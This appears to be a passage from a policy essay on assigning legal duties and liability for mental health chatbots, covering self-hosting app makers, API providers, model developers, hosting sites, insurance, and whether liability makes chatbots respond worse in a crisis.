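Nobody prominent appears to have proposed separate, heavier duties for companies that run their own models. Brown (2023) may come closest, arguing in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that how a developer releases a model should influence who carries which duties. There are two reasons to go further and ask more of these companies.

API providers often do little to check on their customers, which weakens the argument that makers of open-weight apps should carry heavier duties because nobody is checking on them. Cobbe and colleagues observe that AI services typically make few checks, if any, on customers' identities or intentions, and a watchdog group, not OpenAI, publicized the problems with FoloToy's talking bear. If the law assumed that every API provider was watching, it would excuse Fernlight's API-based twin from precautions that nobody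 else was taking.

The better reason for heavier duties is that self-hosters have more control over the model than API customers do, and can keep a copy of the exact version involved in a death. So it is fair to require them to preserve each version for investigators and to check regularly for published faults.

Much heavier duties would push app makers toward APIs, so more companies would receive what people write about their depression. The duties would also make small firms more dependent on a few large suppliers, a trend that already worries Cobbe and colleagues. And they would apply to a careful project like Therabot but not to a careless API customer.

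The categories also overlap, because some cloud companies run open-weight models and sell access to them through an API. An app maker that uses such a service isn't self-hosting, but the cloud company may check nothing beyond payment. The law could avoid this problem by basing duties on who performs each check rather than on these categories. An API customer could count a provider's crisis classifier toward its own duties only if the provider had promised in writing to run it and shared the classifier's results with them.

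### Duties on model developers

Some researchers want rules for the underlying models too. At the FDA meeting, William Agnew and Desmond Ong presented evidence that language models can reinforce delusions and give dangerous guidance, and asked the agency to support stronger evaluation of models used for mental health. Trister also wanted companies to define the intended use and risks at every level, from the general model to the finished clinical product.

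A modest duty on model developers would cost them little. Before releasing a general chat model, a developer could run it through a standard set of conversations about suicide, delusions and other crises, publish the results, and state which uses the model is unfit for. Even a test a hundred times larger than Moore and colleagues' test of therapy bots would cost a tiny fraction of what the developer spent on training.

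Opponents of upstream rules have three main objections. The first is that such rules are imprecise. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) lists as a general consideration that interventions are less precise the further upstream they apply. A rule covering Qwen3 would affect therapy apps, but also people who use the model to translate documents or write software.

Second, developers can't foresee every use of their models or every change made to them. This is a good reason not to hold Alibaba responsible for Fernlight's warmth training, but it doesn't excuse Alibaba from testing its own model.

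Third, developers might stop publishing weights. Clinics and researchers would lose a way to keep conversations on their own machines, and small teams would lose free models. Copies already downloaded would remain, so a careless app maker could keep using an old model while careful ones lost access to safer new ones. This is a strong objection to making developers pay whenever an app goes wrong, but having to publish test results probably wouldn't stop a large company from releasing a model.

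The law would need to protect developers who report test results honestly. If a poor score automatically counted as a defect in court, developers would choose easy tests. A regulator could instead set the test and make developers liable for failing to run it or for hiding the results.

Warnings must also reach app makers. One engineer Widder and Nafus interviewed worked for a company that offered its software both as an open download and through an email sign-up. He preferred the sign-up because it let the company contact its users. A model developer could run a similar mailing list for safety warnings. Joining should probably be voluntary, because anyone can repost a permissively licensed model, and a compulsory list would miss everyone who downloaded a reposted copy.

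### Duties on hosting sites

Sites like Hugging Face have little influence over what a chatbot tells a user. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some companies in a supply chain provide only supporting services that don't meaningfully affect the outcome, and a site that stores files is close to that description. No one seems to be campaigning seriously to hold hosting sites accountable for therapy apps.

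A hosting site is often the only place with a record of both the fine-tuner and the app maker. If an uploader presents a model as suitable for therapy, the site could require the name of the original model, a description of any safety tests, and a statement of known limits. It could also remove models presented as licensed therapists. If Alibaba published a warning about Qwen3, the site could display it on the page of every model derived from Qwen3.

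That would work only if uploaders said where their models came from, and the page for *Psychologist AI* lacks the standard metadata. The site also couldn't test every model, and people could move their uploads elsewhere. It could realistically be required to collect information and act on complaints, but requiring it to guarantee that a model is safe would probably lead it to ban mental health models.

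### Companies that can't pay

All these duties depend on a company wanting to avoid paying for harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains why a company with few assets may not care enough. If it has $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm, it can lose only $30,000, so it treats the harm as if it were $30,000.

Suppose an app maker has $1 million and a 1 percent chance each year of causing $20 million of harm. Better crisis detection would cost $50,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.2 percent. The table leaves out insurers' costs and profits.

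| Yearly amount | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to users | $200,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Firm's expected loss, uninsured | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Premium for full insurance, if the insurer can check the safeguard | $200,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Premium for full insurance, if the insurer can't check | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

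Society gains $160,000 for $50,000, so the firm should buy the safeguard. But an uninsured firm would save itself only $8,000, so it doesn't.

Negligence law improves the firm's incentives slightly. A firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so if a court would accept the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it saves the firm the full $10,000, which is still far too little to justify the purchase. The firm would need more than $5 million in assets before the safeguard was worth buying under negligence, and more than $6.25 million under strict liability.

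Insurance gives the firm a reason to add the safeguard if the premium depends on it. With full cover, the firm would pay $90,000 for the safeguard and the premium together, or $200,000 for the premium alone if it left the safeguard out. But the firm wouldn't buy this insurance unless the law required it, because having neither the insurance nor the safeguard costs it only $10,000 on average.

Required cover of less than $20 million can be enough to change the firm's decision. With a $6 million policy, the safeguard would cut the premium from $60,000 to $12,000. It would also cut the firm's expected loss of its own remaining money by about $7,500, saving about $55,500 in total. The firm would buy the safeguard, but if the harm happened anyway, most of a $20 million loss would remain unpaid.

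In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) warns that compulsory insurance can make companies less careful. If the insurer can't see how careful a company is, the company pays the same premium whatever it does and has less of its own money at stake. Insurance requirements can also exclude people whose activity does more good than harm but who can't afford the premium. A charity with a useful free app could be in that position.

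An insurer could see whether an app has a crisis classifier and staff on call, but might not notice a change to the system prompt. Self-hosting has an advantage because the insurer could test the exact weights and make coverage conditional on the company giving notice before it changes them. An API model could change without the insurer or the app maker noticing.

Shavell also considers making other companies liable for what a poor company does. This reduces risk if they have assets and can control the poor company's behavior. A large API provider meets both conditions fairly well, since it can close the account. Alibaba has the assets but no control over Fernlight after publishing the weights. Shavell's argument therefore supports making API providers share liability in some cases, but it supports making Alibaba pay for Fernlight's mistakes much less.

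### Can app makers buy insurance?

Ordinary business insurance is becoming less dependable for AI companies. Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Verisk's definition of generative AI covers any system that can create "content or responses", including text, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The law firm Fenwick says one exclusion removes cover for bodily injury arising from generative AI. That would presumably include injuries from a suicide attempt a chatbot encouraged.

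It isn't clear how many insurers use these exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were filing to use them. One specialist, McMullin, expected most types of policy to include some version of the exclusions soon, but said insurers were still deciding how broad to make them. *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims*, an article on the law firm Wiley's website, says insurers may want exclusions written specifically for mental health risks from AI.

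Some insurers sell special AI policies. AI Productivity describes one from Chaucer and other members of the Lloyd's insurance market that covers false outputs, changes in a model's behavior and breaches of AI regulations. The harmful outputs it lists are mainly commercial, such as defamation and leaks of trade secrets. No insurer seems to advertise a policy designed for mental health chatbots, although some may negotiate one privately.

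Fenwick compares AI with cyberattacks, which insurers first covered by default, then excluded, and later insured under separate policies. If AI insurance develops the same way, companies like Fernlight may eventually find suitable cover. Until then, a law requiring every app maker to carry such cover could amount to a ban.

Insurance also costs users money. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if their insurance costs rise by more than the extra safety is worth. This is a reason to require only moderate cover, which would still give victims some compensation if an app's maker is insolvent.

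A compensation fund could fill the gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) discusses no-fault compensation for harm from AI agents, which would pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. App makers could finance the fund with a per-subscriber fee. But a flat fee would have the same weakness as a flat premium, so the fund would need to charge careful companies less. It would also have to decide whether an app had contributed to a suicide attempt, which is often the hardest question in a lawsuit.

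### Does liability make chatbots worse in a crisis?

A more fundamental objection is that liability could harm the people it is meant to protect. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh point out that nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help. Some fear stigma, losing a job, or a visit from the police. A chatbot is always available, and many people find it easier to be candid with one.

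Miers and Yeh argue that no company can prevent every suicide, and that a company facing lawsuits over any conversation later linked to harm will protect itself by having its chatbot show a crisis line number at the first sign of distress or end the conversation. Some users will feel ashamed or rejected, and some already know the number and wanted something else. The company will also invest less in detecting suicidal thoughts, because working on the problem exposes it to more claims.

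They cite a study of more than 1,000 Replika users, 30 of whom said the app had helped them avoid suicide, as evidence of what users could lose. They suggest protecting companies from some lawsuits, as Section 230 protects social networks. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* supports them with a case from before Section 230, in which the ruling left online services that moderated posts more exposed to lawsuits than those that didn't.

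Readers of the Techdirt article replied that manufacturers of physical products don't get such protection. One wrote that a physical object that sometimes persuaded people to kill themselves would quickly be taken off the shelves, however useful others found it. Another noted that companies have recalled toys after a single child's death. Lawfare gives the related, standard economic argument that the prospect of paying damages encourages companies to test products and add precautions when these cost less than the harm they prevent.

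Miers and Yeh are right that a bad rule could produce useless crisis messages. If a law counts only whether an app displayed a phone number, app makers will display it constantly. But Miers and Yeh overstate current liability, because a user who sues for negligence must prove more than that the injury followed a conversation. A court could also find it careless to abandon a suicidal person in the middle of a conversation.

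The evidence from Replika users doesn't show how liability changes chatbots. The users were reporting their own impressions, as Techdirt acknowledges, and the study didn't compare companies facing different legal risks. The comparison with Section 230 is also imperfect, because a chatbot writes its own replies.

A general liability shield would protect Fernlight's keyword list, the kind of blunt response that Miers and Yeh criticize, and give the founders less reason to replace it. Lawmakers could instead protect only companies that earn it. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes giving companies immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure, and Utah's defense for companies with a safety policy is a narrow version of this. The protection should cover reasonable judgments in difficult conversations, but not skipped tests or ignored warnings.

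Official approval shouldn't fully protect companies either. At the FDA meeting, Michael Abrams of Public Citizen warned that companies could use the agency's authorization as a shield, making it harder for harmed users to get compensation.

### What should a self-hosting app maker have to do?

A law could set duties for any company that runs its own model and invites people to talk about their distress. API customers should meet the same duties, but could rely on their provider for some of the work.

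| Duty | What the self-hosting app maker does | What an API provider might share | What an API provider can't take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before launch | Tests the model, system prompt and guardrails together, including crises that build up slowly; repeats the tests after each change | Tests of the original model | Tests of the finished app |
| Crisis protocol | Runs a classifier on the whole conversation; helps the user reach a person without abruptly ending the chat; has trained staff on call | A second classifier and urgent alerts | What the user sees, and any follow-up |
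| Monitoring | Has a clinician review a sample of conversations; looks for missed crises and signs of dependence | Warnings about problems across many apps | Checking how the app's users are doing |
| Incident reports | Records serious harm, reports it to a regulator, and tells the model's developer if the model may be at fault | Its own logs and a report of what it detected | Investigating the app's design and contacting the user |
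| Version records | Keeps every version of the weights, prompt and filters, with the dates of use | Copies of old models and notice of changes | Records of the app maker's prompts and filters |
| Named responsible person | Gives one person the authority to switch off the app, and publishes how to contact them | A contact for emergencies | Responsibility for the app |

The first two duties matter most because they can prevent harm. The version records would let someone investigating a death compare the original weights with the altered ones.

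Woebot, an earlier mental health chatbot that relied mainly on scripted replies, had a thorough system for monitoring safety. Its founder, Alison Darcy, writes in the American Academy's publication that a paid outside doctor led a safety committee that met regularly. Another specialist monitored safety events, and staff had to report serious ones within 24 hours of learning about them. The company detected no serious events among more than 1.5 million people. Some of those people very likely had a crisis while they were using the app, so this result probably reflects the limits of detection as much as Woebot's safety.

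Darcy also warns that the system was expensive and slow. She argues that companies may act as if they were unregulated when doing the right thing costs too much. Fernlight's four founders couldn't copy Woebot's committee, biostatistician and research assistants, but they could use a free classifier, keep a folder of old versions, and pay for a few hours of a clinician's time each week.

The law could make some duties depend on an app's number of users. Every app should have basic tests, a crisis protocol, version records and a named person from its first day. Larger apps could also need independent audits and insurance. Small companies could share the cost of testing. Miguel Amador of Complear Health told the FDA's committee that the current system lacked shared testing facilities, among other things.

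Human help is harder to provide cheaply. Chase Chick, who runs an app in which licensed counselors step in, told the committee that the rules must require enough professionals for the number of users. If Fernlight can afford staff for only 500 subscribers, it should stop accepting new ones at 500. Its API-based counterpart should have the same limit, because an API provider can flag a message but has nobody to support the person who sent it.
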